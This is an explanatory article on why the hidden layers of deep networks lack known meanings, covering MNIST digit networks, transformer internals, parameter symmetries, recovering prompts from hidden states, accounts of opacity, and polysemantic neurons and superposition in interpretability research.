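# Why the inner representations of deep networks are opaque, and how explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability try to recover their meaning

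## What do a network's inputs and outputs represent, and how do we know?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small, adjustable calculations. The calculations are arranged in layers, each of which takes its numbers from the one before, and a deep network has several layers between its input and its output. Deep networks recognise faces, translate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A training procedure adjusts the calculations until the outputs are right, so the designers do not write the rules the network follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it this way: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People therefore know what a network's input and output numbers stand for, but mostly do not know what the numbers in between stand for. Explainable AI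 and mechanistic interpretability are two overlapping fields of research that try to find out.

### A network that reads digits

The usual teaching example is recognizing handwritten digits. MNIST, a public collection of scanned digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels and labeled with the correct digit. A network that names the digit in one of these images could have 784 input units, one per pixel, followed by two hidden layers of 50 units each and 10 output units. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, uses "hidden" to mean only "not an input or an output".

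Every unit produces one number for a given image, its activation. For an input unit this is just the brightness of its pixel, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A unit in the first hidden layer takes all 784 of those numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and squashes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

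A large positive total gives an activation near 1, a large negative total gives one near 0, and a total of exactly 0 gives 0.5. The second hidden layer applies the same calculation to the 50 activations of the first, and the output layer applies it to the 50 activations of the second. The first hidden layer has 39,250 weights and biases, the second has 2,550 and the output layer has 510, or 42,310 in all. The activations of one layer form a vector (an ordered list of numbers), so the network's internal activity for any one image consists of two vectors of 50 numbers each.

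Training sets the 42,310 weights and biases, which start out random. The label on each training image supplies a target. For a picture of a 6 the target is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), with the 1 in the place that stands for six. A cost function then measures how far the real outputs lie from the targets:

C = (1/2n) Σ ‖y(x) − a(x)‖²

Here n is the number of training images, y(x) is the target for image x, a(x) is the network's output vector, and the sum runs over all the images. Gradient descent uses calculus to find the slope of C with respect to each weight, moves each weight a small step downhill, Δw = −ε ∂C/∂w, where ε sets the step size, and repeats this many times. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described how to compute all the slopes efficiently by working backwards from the output layer to the earlier ones. The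 cost C includes a target for every output unit but none for the hidden units.

### Where the meanings at the two ends come from

We know what an input means because someone wrote it down. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that each pixel is one byte, with 0 for white background and 255 for black foreground, and that the pixels are stored row by row. The files are not in a standard image format, so anyone who wants to open them has to write a small program from that description. The labels are also single bytes, stored in a separate file. A byte with the value 7 represents an almost white pixel in the image file and the digit seven in the label file, and it is impossible to tell which from the byte alone.

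The record also contains facts that nobody could guess from the numbers. The original scans were pure black and white, and the greys came from smoothing when the makers of the database resized them. A mid-grey pixel therefore carries no information about how hard the writer pressed.

An output unit gets its meaning from the labels. The seventh output stands for six because training raised its activation on images that people had labelled 6. If someone had swapped the labels 3 and 8 throughout the training set, the same procedure would have produced a network whose fourth output stood for eight. The output format is also a choice. Four on/off outputs would be enough to represent ten digits, since 2⁴ = 16. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* considers that design but uses ten outputs because the network learned better with them.

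None of this covers the 100 hidden units, which 3Blue1Brown's introduction for beginners, *But what is a Neural Network?*, marks as "a giant question mark". 3Blue1Brown used a smaller network, with two hidden layers of 16 units, to test one plausible guess: that the first hidden layer detects little edges and the second assembles them into loops and strokes. The network got about 96% of new digits right, but in *Analyzing our neural network* its first-layer weights, drawn as pictures, look "almost random", with some loose blobs and no clean edges. Looking at weight pictures is a crude test, and this is only one small network, so the units may still represent something. Even so, the result shows that a sensible guess about them can be wrong.

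The same network classified random noise as a "5" with high confidence. We can call this a mistake because the designers decided in advance what that output unit would represent. Nobody specified what a hidden unit should represent, so an activation of 0.9 there can't be wrong in the same way.

In a network without hidden layers, every weight connects a pixel at a known position to a known digit, so all the units have assigned meanings. Hidden units have no assigned meanings, but adding them greatly reduces errors. The table of results kept by LeCun and colleagues lists a test error rate of 12.0% for a network without hidden layers, 4.7% for one with a hidden layer of 300 units, and 2.95% for one with two hidden layers of 500 and 150 units.

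### What a known input code leaves out

Even when we know the input code exactly, it gives us only low-level meaning, namely how bright the image is at each place. Krishna (2026), in *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture, calls the distance between that and "cat" the semantic gap. A colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels is a block of 1,440,000 whole numbers between 0 and 255, none of which means "cat". Moving the camera slightly changes all the numbers, even though the photograph still shows a cat. Krishna also shows three altered copies of a portrait, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted, that are all the same pixel-by-pixel distance from the original.

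MNIST is an easier case. In the results that LeCun and colleagues list, finding the training image with the nearest pixel values and copying its label gets about 95 to 97% of the test digits right. But the makers of the database had already scaled every digit to the same size and centred it, which removes much of the variation that makes photographs hard. Krishna sees no obvious way to write a rule by hand for recognising a cat in an ordinary photograph. Any property of that kind has to emerge after the input, in the layers whose code nobody wrote.

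### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, a design in which the two ends look different but the same problem returns, and returns sooner.

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a fixed dictionary to give each one a number. Anyone with the dictionary can look up which string of characters a number stands for. The network then replaces each number with that token's row in its embedding table, which is a long vector. If the dictionary has 50,000 entries and each vector has 1,000 numbers, the table holds 50 million numbers, and training sets all of them.

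Each token's vector is the start of its residual stream, a running vector to which the later parts of the network keep adding. A transformer layer makes two additions, one from an attention block and one from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

The vectors in the residual stream after layer l are therefore the embeddings plus everything that all the blocks so far have added.

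Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. It then multiplies the result by another set of learned weights and adds it to the residual stream. An MLP block works on one position at a time and closely resembles the hidden layers of the digit network. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, usually producing a much longer vector, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. When people talk about a transformer's neurons, they usually mean the units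 in the middle of an MLP block.

The network's last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Like the ten digit outputs, these scores have known meanings because the network is trained to match labels. Here the label is the token that actually came next in the text.

In the digit network, the known code covers all 784 input activations and stops at the first hidden layer. In a transformer, it stops at the token number, because the embedding vector is learned. Barez and colleagues count the embedding and the unembedding among the learned parameters that mechanistic work has to study. Before the first attention block, we can still match an embedding vector to its token by finding the same row in the embedding table, but we can't look up what the individual numbers in that row contribute. After that block, the vector also contains information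 from other tokens.

Tokens have a semantic gap too. The token "bank" has the same number in the dictionary whether the sentence is about money or a river. If the network's behaviour depends on which meaning is intended, something after the embedding table must distinguish the two.

### Vehicle and content

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses as a stand-in for it. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content, and *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends this distinction to AI researchers. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing, such as the activation of a unit or a direction in a layer's activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a curve or a dog's head. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

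The same bits in a computer file can represent different things, depending on how they are decoded. *Binary and Data Representation*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Systems*, gives the example of the bits 01011010. They are the letter Z in a text editor, but could be part of a fish's tail fin in a graphics program that reads two bits per cell. Erasmatazz's *Numbers and Meaning* uses the number 72, which can be a capital H, the height of a sound wave at one instant, or an instruction to the processor of an Apple II. Similarly, the 784 bytes of an MNIST digit can form a picture of a 6 when displayed in rows of 28, or a tenth of a second of noise when played through a loudspeaker at 8,000 bytes per second.

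Someone chose a file's decoder and wrote it down, but the nearest thing a hidden layer has to a decoder is the rest of the network, which turns the layer's 50 numbers into a digit without describing what they represent. Philosophers disagree about what makes a vehicle, such as these numbers, represent one content rather than another when no person has assigned it.

The word "feature" blurs the distinction between a property and the part of the network that represents it, as *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows with examples from well-known interpretability papers. It can mean a property of the world or the picture, like fur, or a piece of the network, "connected by weights" to other pieces. Barez and colleagues use the second sense, defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space. It is clearer to keep the word for the property and to speak of the direction or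 unit that represents it. Which properties the network represents is a separate question from where and in what form it represents them, and researchers can get one right and the other wrong.

### Explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability

Explainable AI (XAI) is the broad effort to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. It is older than deep learning. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis, which was fairly easy because people had written those rules. For deep networks, the typical XAI method scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it counted towards the answer. Such a score is called an attribution, and a picture of the scores laid over an image is called a saliency map. Attributions describe the network's decisions in terms of its inputs, whose encoding is known.

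Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal representations and computations to explain how they produce its behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 while at OpenAI. Olah wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits (small groups of connected components that carry out one identifiable computation) from saliency maps, which were then the main method for image networks but were increasingly doubted. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code.

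The name has spread beyond circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that some people use it strictly, for work that establishes causes inside the network, and others loosely, for any study of activations or weights. It is also used for whatever one particular community of researchers produces, and even for all research on interpreting AI. The community matters because language researchers had been studying the insides of their models since at least 2016 without using the label. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), when the circuits researchers moved from images to language, some of the established language researchers accused them of "rediscovering" known methods, and the newcomers answered that their detailed mechanistic explanations went deeper.

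Barez and colleagues offer a stricter test. Work counts as mechanistic if it examines the network's internals and supports its causal claims with interventions, which means deliberately changing an internal state and observing the effect. Under this test, several methods can be mechanistic in some studies and not in others. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a layer's activations, shows only that the information can be extracted. If researchers then alter the activations along the direction the probe has found, and the network's behaviour changes to match, the study counts as mechanistic. Attribution can also qualify, since the technique that scores pixels can also score hidden units.

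Many writers treat mechanistic interpretability as a branch of explainable AI, while others treat the two as rival schools, so a paper's label is a poor guide to its evidence. It is safer to check which part of the network the researchers examined and whether they changed anything there.

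## Why does training leave hidden layers without known meanings?

The cost C depends only on the digit network's outputs, so two settings of the weights and biases that give the same outputs for every image have the same cost, even if their hidden layers differ. Training adjusts the hidden units by following the slope of C. But the slope for a hidden unit depends on the weights that currently lead out of it, so it gives only a direction of improvement from the network's current settings. It does not specify edges, loops or any other property for the unit to represent.

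### Different hidden codes for the same outputs

Suppose we swap two units in the first hidden layer and move their incoming and outgoing weights along with them. The second layer now adds up the same products in a different order, so nothing changes at the output. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, where P is a matrix that reorders the units, the algebra is short:

(W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

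The first step works because σ acts on each number separately, so reordering the numbers before applying σ gives the same result as reordering them afterward, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) points out. Fifty units have 50! possible orders, about 3 × 10⁶⁴. With two hidden layers, the digit network has 50! × 50!, or about 9 × 10¹²⁸, equivalent versions. The random starting weights determine which one training produces. If two units had started out swapped, every later step would have been the same with those two units swapped. The label "seventeenth hidden unit" therefore means nothing outside one particular network, whereas the seventeenth pixel always has the same place in the image.

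Reordering units is fairly harmless, since each unit still responds to the same images and we could find it again in its new position. Rescaling, however, changes a unit's activations. Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with 0. If we double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias, its activation doubles, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. For example, an activation of 0.4 with an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 1.2 to the next layer, and so does an activation of 0.8 with an outgoing weight of 1.5. The same holds for any positive factor, so we can't tell whether an activation is strong or weak from its value alone. A ReLU layer of d units therefore has d! orderings plus one free scaling factor per unit, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026).

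The S-shaped function in the digit network doesn't allow this rescaling, but it allows a flip. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias turns an activation of 0.9 into 0.1. We can compensate exactly by replacing each outgoing weight w with −w and adding w to the bias of the unit it leads to. So we can't assume that a high activation means a feature is present and a low one means it is absent. With two choices for each of the 100 hidden units, the number of equivalent versions rises to about 10¹⁵⁹.

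Where no function acts on the units one by one, there is even more freedom. Take a hidden layer that only multiplies by matrices. For any invertible matrix G,

W₂W₁x = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x

G can rotate the whole hidden space, or stretch and shear it, and the next matrix undoes the change. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, find the same freedom in the attention blocks of transformers. An attention head computes a match score between a query and a key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. If G transforms all the queries and the inverse transpose of G transforms all the keys, every match score stays the same. The third number in a query vector therefore has no meaning of its own. The residual stream has nearly the same freedom, because the blocks add vectors to it and read from it through matrices. If we ignore the rescaling step,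 we could rotate the entire stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the language model's outputs.

ReLU prevents this. Applied to the activations (3, −1), it gives (3, 0). If we first rotate (3, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (2.8, 1.4), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (3, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the axes matter. Researchers call a set of axes a privileged basis when the network's design treats them differently from other directions in the same space. The neurons of an MLP block form a privileged basis. Nothing in the design singles out the coordinates of the residual stream, but an optimizer that sets a separate step size for each weight could still make some of them stand out.

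A privileged basis is a good reason to look at single neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron stands for one thing. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

### What happens when the same training runs twice

All these changes keep the function exactly the same. Two real training runs that start from different random weights usually end with different functions as well, and the hidden layers can then differ in more interesting ways. A tiny example is XOR, the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two ReLU units are enough, and they can do it like this:

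ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

or like this:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Both formulas are right on all four training inputs. In the first network, (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical hidden activations, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce different ones. In the second network, the reverse is true. "Which input is larger?" describes the first network's hidden layer well but not the second's, which depends only on the sum of the inputs. The two functions can also differ on other inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.

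Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starts and found six distinct solutions in two families. For each solution, they tabulated how similar the hidden activations were for every pair of inputs. The tables from one family were nearly uncorrelated with those from the other.

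They then showed that even networks with exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated tables. They added a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero, copied it and scaled up the copies. The outputs stay the same, but the idle units now dominate the comparison between hidden states. These networks were built by hand with one hidden layer, so they prove that such differences are possible, but not that training tends to produce them. A preference for small weights removes much of this freedom. Among the equivalent versions of each XOR solution, all those with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same table, and idle units contribute nothing to it. Many training recipes penalize large weights, which may help, but the penalty is the same for every ordering of the units and for every rotation of a purely linear layer.

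Comparisons of full-sized networks have given mixed results. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compared image networks with different random starts and found only a few small groups of neurons that matched in a simple way. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found some individual neurons that activate on the same inputs in separately trained copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), in its review of earlier work, reports that these neurons tended to have interpretable meanings. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how four language models with different seeds reacted to various kinds of token, and reports "an astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure. The models also differed, but the researchers examined only one of the four closely and don't know what caused the differences.

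So some neurons reappear in the next run, and broad patterns may reappear more often. A separate dispute is whether the pattern of similarities between inputs converges as models improve. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove for a simple linear network that the training procedure decides whether distances between hidden states agree across runs. The distances can differ because of the same freedom to choose G, since a linear output layer can undo any invertible change to the code before it. Several of their predictions failed on trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Anyone who has worked out what a neuron does in one network still has to check whether the next network has such a neuron.

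### Is the information lost, or only the key?

Up to this point the problem has been a missing key: the hidden numbers contain something, and nobody knows how to read it. But some of the input might really be gone by the time it reaches a deep layer. Information theory gives a limit in one direction. Write I(x; h) for the mutual information between the input and a layer, meaning the number of bits by which knowing h reduces our uncertainty about x. The data processing inequality then says that

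I(x; h₁) ≥ I(x; h₂) ≥ I(x; y)

where h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden layers and y is the output. Each layer takes its numbers only from the layer before, so it can't contain any information about the image that the previous layer lacked. The inequality doesn't say how much disappears, and it says nothing about how easy the rest is to use. The pixels of a photograph contain at least as much information about whether it shows a cat as any hidden layer does. A later layer may simply have it in a form that one multiplication can pick out.

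In *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, Badger (2022) tried to reconstruct images from a layer's output to measure how much information image networks lose. He gave ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, a picture of a Dalmatian and recorded one layer's output. He then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the layer's output was nearly the same. If the layer keeps all the information in the picture, this search should recover the Dalmatian.

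The images reconstructed from the early layers matched the original almost perfectly. From the fourth of the five stages onwards, they showed a cartoonish dog with the wrong spots. In an untrained ResNet50, the picture faded with depth, and the spots also vanished at the fourth stage. Lack of room can't explain the lost detail, because the fourth stage has over 369,000 outputs and the image has only 268,203 numbers.

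The search was strong enough to find images that matched the recorded activations more closely than a slightly noisy copy of the original photograph did. In the deepest stage of the untrained network, the match kept improving as the search went on, even while the image moved further from the Dalmatian. Many different images must therefore produce nearly the same activations.

Some of this loss can be shown exactly. If a layer averages two pixels and gets 2.5, the pixels could have been 2 and 3, or 1 and 4. ReLU turns every negative number into 0, so if it zeroes half of each layer, the next layer has to be twice as wide to keep all the information. *Input Representations and Depth*, Badger's longer account of the experiments, reports that the input can be reconstructed almost perfectly from ResNet50's first layer just before its pooling step, which merges neighbouring values, but less accurately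 just after it.

Other information is recoverable in theory but can be lost in practice. Badger built an untrained network of three matrix layers that was invertible in theory, so its exact output would give back the exact image. But Badger found that tiny changes to the output corresponded to enormous changes in the input, so an almost exact output could give back nonsense.

Training made the early layers of ResNet50 better at preserving images, including one of a Tesla coil, which isn't among the categories it learned. Badger trained another copy to sort 10,000 images of pure noise into 100 arbitrary classes, and when he tried to reconstruct the Tesla coil from its later layers, he got noise. He concludes that late layers "reflect the training dataset's content far more than the input itself". I would be cautious about that conclusion, because when many images fit the same activations,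 the search returns only one of them, and which one depends partly on the starting point and any smoothing. The experiment is good evidence that the coil's details no longer determine the late activations, but weaker evidence that these activations represent noise.

### Language models keep the whole prompt

In standard transformer language models, by contrast, every prompt almost certainly has its own final hidden state, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For any two different prompts, the distance between their final states is a function of the network's weights. If all the network's parts are smooth in a strong sense, which holds for activation functions such as GELU but not for ReLU, that distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. It isn't zero for all weights, because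 some weights can be constructed that give the two prompts different final states. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and the proof shows that a finite number of gradient descent steps can't move them into it.

They also searched for collisions directly and found none in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. Then they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. Coarse rounding can break the guarantee. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found some at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

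SipIt, the method for recovering the prompt, needs the model and the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the candidates in random order took over an hour, so most of the speed comes from using gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

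If we had only the state at the last position, the answer would still be unique, but there would be around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts and no known efficient way to search them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes between having a single correct answer and being able to compute it.

Differences in inputs and architecture help explain the contrast with Badger's results. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, and hidden states lie in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so there is plenty of room to give each prompt a distinct state. Images vary almost continuously, and ResNet50 uses ReLU and pooling, which map some different inputs to the same output.

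For language models, then, the information is in the hidden states, and we lack only a way to interpret it. Nikolaou and colleagues go further and say that their result gives "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses". It does rule out one explanation for a method's failure to find some property of the prompt in the final state, namely that the model discarded the prompt.

But SipIt uses the model as a lookup table, which doesn't require knowing what any number in the state stands for. The theorem also holds for an untrained model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about money or rivers, yet its hidden states identify every prompt containing "bank". In an experiment we already have the prompt, and recovering it doesn't show whether the state separates the two meanings of "bank" in a way that the later layers use.

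Perfect recovery of the prompt from a hidden state makes some decoding results harder to interpret. If the state determines the prompt, it also determines every fact that follows from the prompt, including whether the prompt has a prime number of letters. A sufficiently powerful decoder could extract that fact even if the model never computes it.

### Why depth makes it worse

A unit in the digit network's first hidden layer has no assigned meaning, but we can at least write it as a formula in pixel values, using 784 weights and one bias. A unit in the second layer has only 50 weights and a bias, which looks simpler until we ask what the weights apply to. A weight of 1.7 on unit 12 tells us little if we don't know what unit 12 represents. To write the second-layer unit in terms of pixels, we have to substitute the formulas for all 50 first-layer units:

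a = σ(Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) + c)

This takes 39,301 numbers for a single unit. Reordering, rescaling or flipping the first layer's units also changes the second layer's weights, so those weights fit only one of many arbitrary versions of the first layer's encoding. In a transformer, the chain of layers can be dozens of blocks long.

Researchers can study a deep unit without understanding the layers between it and the input, by showing the network many images and seeing which ones activate the unit. This method finds correlations between the input and the unit's activation, but doesn't explain how the network computes that activation.

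### Too large, or lacking a concept?

Philosophers of science disagree about what makes a network opaque. One account attributes opacity to size. Experts can't see why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, or how the training data led to its weights, and the account treats these as separate problems. To find the cause of each, it proposes adding a suspected cause to a model that everyone agrees is transparent, such as a small decision tree, and checking whether the model becomes opaque.

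Only size makes a trained network opaque, because nobody can keep track of a million nested conditions. Non-linear functions don't, since small decision trees are non-linear and people follow them easily, and neither do continuous numbers. Training on small batches in a particular order is enough to hide how the weights came about, but it doesn't make the finished model harder to follow.

On this account, the hidden units' lack of assigned meanings isn't a problem in itself. A hidden unit is a shorthand for a combination of inputs, just as mass is a shorthand for volume times density, and people handle such shorthands well in small models. The XOR networks above support this, since we could work out in a few lines what their hidden units computed, even though nobody had assigned them meanings. The account's author admits having no proof that size is the only cause. *There Will Be a Scientific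 Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about training. It says that since researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, the central challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*".

On a rival account, opacity has two dimensions, how the network learned and what it learned, and explaining one needn't explain the other. In its main example, physicists trained a deep network to pick out interesting particle collisions in simulated data, using fairly raw measurements such as momentum. Simpler methods did much better when they also received quantities that physicists had derived by hand, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. The deep network improved only a little when given these quantities, which suggests that it had already learned something equivalent.

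In a second study, physicists removed information about one quantity at a time from the data and watched the network's accuracy fall. For one type of hypothetical particle, removing the mass alone left the network unable to detect it. The physicists found out what the network relied on without looking at how it learned.

Both studies worked because the physicists already had the concept of mass and could test for it. In a real discovery, the useful quantity might be one nobody has thought of yet. On this account, the weights and hidden activations therefore have no content of their own, and the model's interpretation comes entirely from the meanings people gave its inputs and outputs. One can accept the worry about missing concepts without accepting this conclusion.

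The two accounts suggest different remedies. If size is the problem, we should approximate the network with a smaller one and accept some loss of accuracy. If we lack the concept, a smaller network may not help. For example, a particle's mass in suitable units is √(E² − p²), where E is its energy and p its momentum. Someone who had never heard of mass could follow every step of that formula and predict exactly what a hidden unit computing it would do, without knowing that the unit stood for a property of the particle that stays the same however fast it moves. I think size better explains why we can't follow the computation in a large network, but following the computation isn't always enough to know what a hidden unit represents.

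## Does each hidden unit stand for one thing?

If the digit network had four on/off outputs, it could give its answer in binary. Six would be the pattern 0110, and no single unit would stand for six. The unit for the twos place would be on for 2, 3, 6 and 7. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on back-propagation, called this kind of code a distributed representation, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. The ten outputs of the real network are a local representation, with one unit per digit.

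Training doesn't force a hidden layer either to give each concept its own unit or to spread concepts across many units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits Paul Smolensky with pointing out in 1986 that the concepts a network computes with need not line up with its individual neurons.

The twos-place unit, which fires on 2, 3, 6 and 7, would baffle someone who had never heard of binary, since the shapes of those digits have little in common. The unit has a single meaning, but only someone who knows binary can see it. It therefore helps to separate an observation from its explanations, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* does. Polysemanticity is the observation that many neurons fire on several seemingly unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis is that this happens because a layer stores more features than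 it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The textbook cases come from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. They thought the network had stored the feature in neurons with spare capacity and that later layers would recover it. Cammarata recounts this finding in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, but rejects his original conclusion.

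If the old conclusion is right and networks pack features wherever they fit, that is a problem for anyone studying neurons one at a time. The network could have packed its features in many other ways, so we can learn almost nothing about one feature from the others that share its neuron.

### Five features in two dimensions

A small example shows how two numbers can hold five features. Take a hidden layer of two units, so that its state h is a point in a plane. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 72 degrees between neighbours:

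W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (0.309, 0.951), W₃ = (−0.809, 0.588), W₄ = (−0.809, −0.588), W₅ = (0.309, −0.951)

When several features are active, h is the sum of their arrows. To read a feature back out, we multiply h by that feature's arrow entry by entry and add up the products. If feature 1 alone is active, at strength 1, then h = (1, 0) and the five readouts are

1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309

Only the first should differ from 0. The others are interference, which arises because the arrows overlap. If we subtract 0.309 from every readout and apply ReLU, we get

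0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0

and the interference is gone. The same trick works for each of the other four features. It has a price even here, because a feature active at strength 0.3 would disappear along with the noise.

Now let features 1 and 3 be active together. Their arrows are 144 degrees apart and partly cancel, which leaves h = (0.191, 0.588). The readouts are 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5 and −0.5, and after subtracting and rectifying we get

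0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0

The layer now outputs only feature 2, which lies between the two active features and is absent from the input. It recovers neighbouring features correctly, so 1 and 2 together give 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. But five of the ten possible pairs are 144 degrees apart, and all of them fail in this way.

Whether the arrangement is worth using depends on how often features are active at the same time. If five features are each active half the time, independently of one another, two or more are active on 81% of inputs, but if each is active 1% of the time, this falls to about one input in a thousand. Researchers call rarely active features sparse, and most things a language model could represent, such as a particular river or footballer, are very sparse.

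The first unit in this layer responds to all five features. Its activation is the first coordinate of h, so it is 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for features 2 and 5, and −0.809 for features 3 and 4. Turning all five arrows by the same angle would give the unit a different mixture but leave every readout unchanged.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, an enormous number of directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another, so each pair of features interferes much less than in a plane.

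### What the toy models found

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training finds such arrangements without help. They invented the inputs, so they knew exactly which features there were. Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the features into a smaller hidden layer and rebuild them:

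h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss was Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ makes errors on some features cost more than errors on others.

With two hidden dimensions and five features that were always active, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features became sparse, it stored more of them and let them overlap. With 20 features in five dimensions, a version without the ReLU kept only the five most important, however sparse the features were. As sparsity rose, the ReLU version added less important features, at first in opposite pairs, with one feature on the positive side of a line and the other on the negative side. A ReLU can separate such a pair perfectly unless both features are active. Sparser features produced other shapes. A negative bias b serves the same purpose as the −0.309 in the plane.

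This shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues warned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The toy model also applies no activation function to h, so its two or five hidden numbers are not neurons in the strict sense. They resemble a transformer's residual stream more than the middle of an MLP block, a difference that matters for the later dispute.

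Storing features is also easier than computing with them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a one-layer MLP that checks every pair among m features to see whether both are present. The number of neurons it needs grows roughly as m^(2/3). For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs and m^(2/3) is 100, though the formula leaves out constants and logarithms that can be large. This design proves that suitable weights exist, but the evidence that training finds them is weaker. One trained toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but according to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, its advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs and vanished without it.

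### Automated descriptions, and the bleak results of 2023

The first large surveys of language-model neurons suggested that most neurons are hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project at OpenAI automated the work. One language model read passages on which a neuron fired strongly and wrote a short description of the neuron. A model then predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone, and the score measured how well the predictions tracked the real activations. Cammarata reports that about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Results like these led many researchers to turn to sparse autoencoders, which replace a layer's neurons with a larger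 set of learned units.

However, a low score can also result from a poor description. If a neuron responds to three things and its strongest activations all come from one of them, a description based on those activations will miss the other two. *NeuronScope* (2026) separates a neuron's strong activations by meaning, then checks the explanation against the activations and revises it. On three open models, its descriptions matched the actual activations better than descriptions written in one pass.

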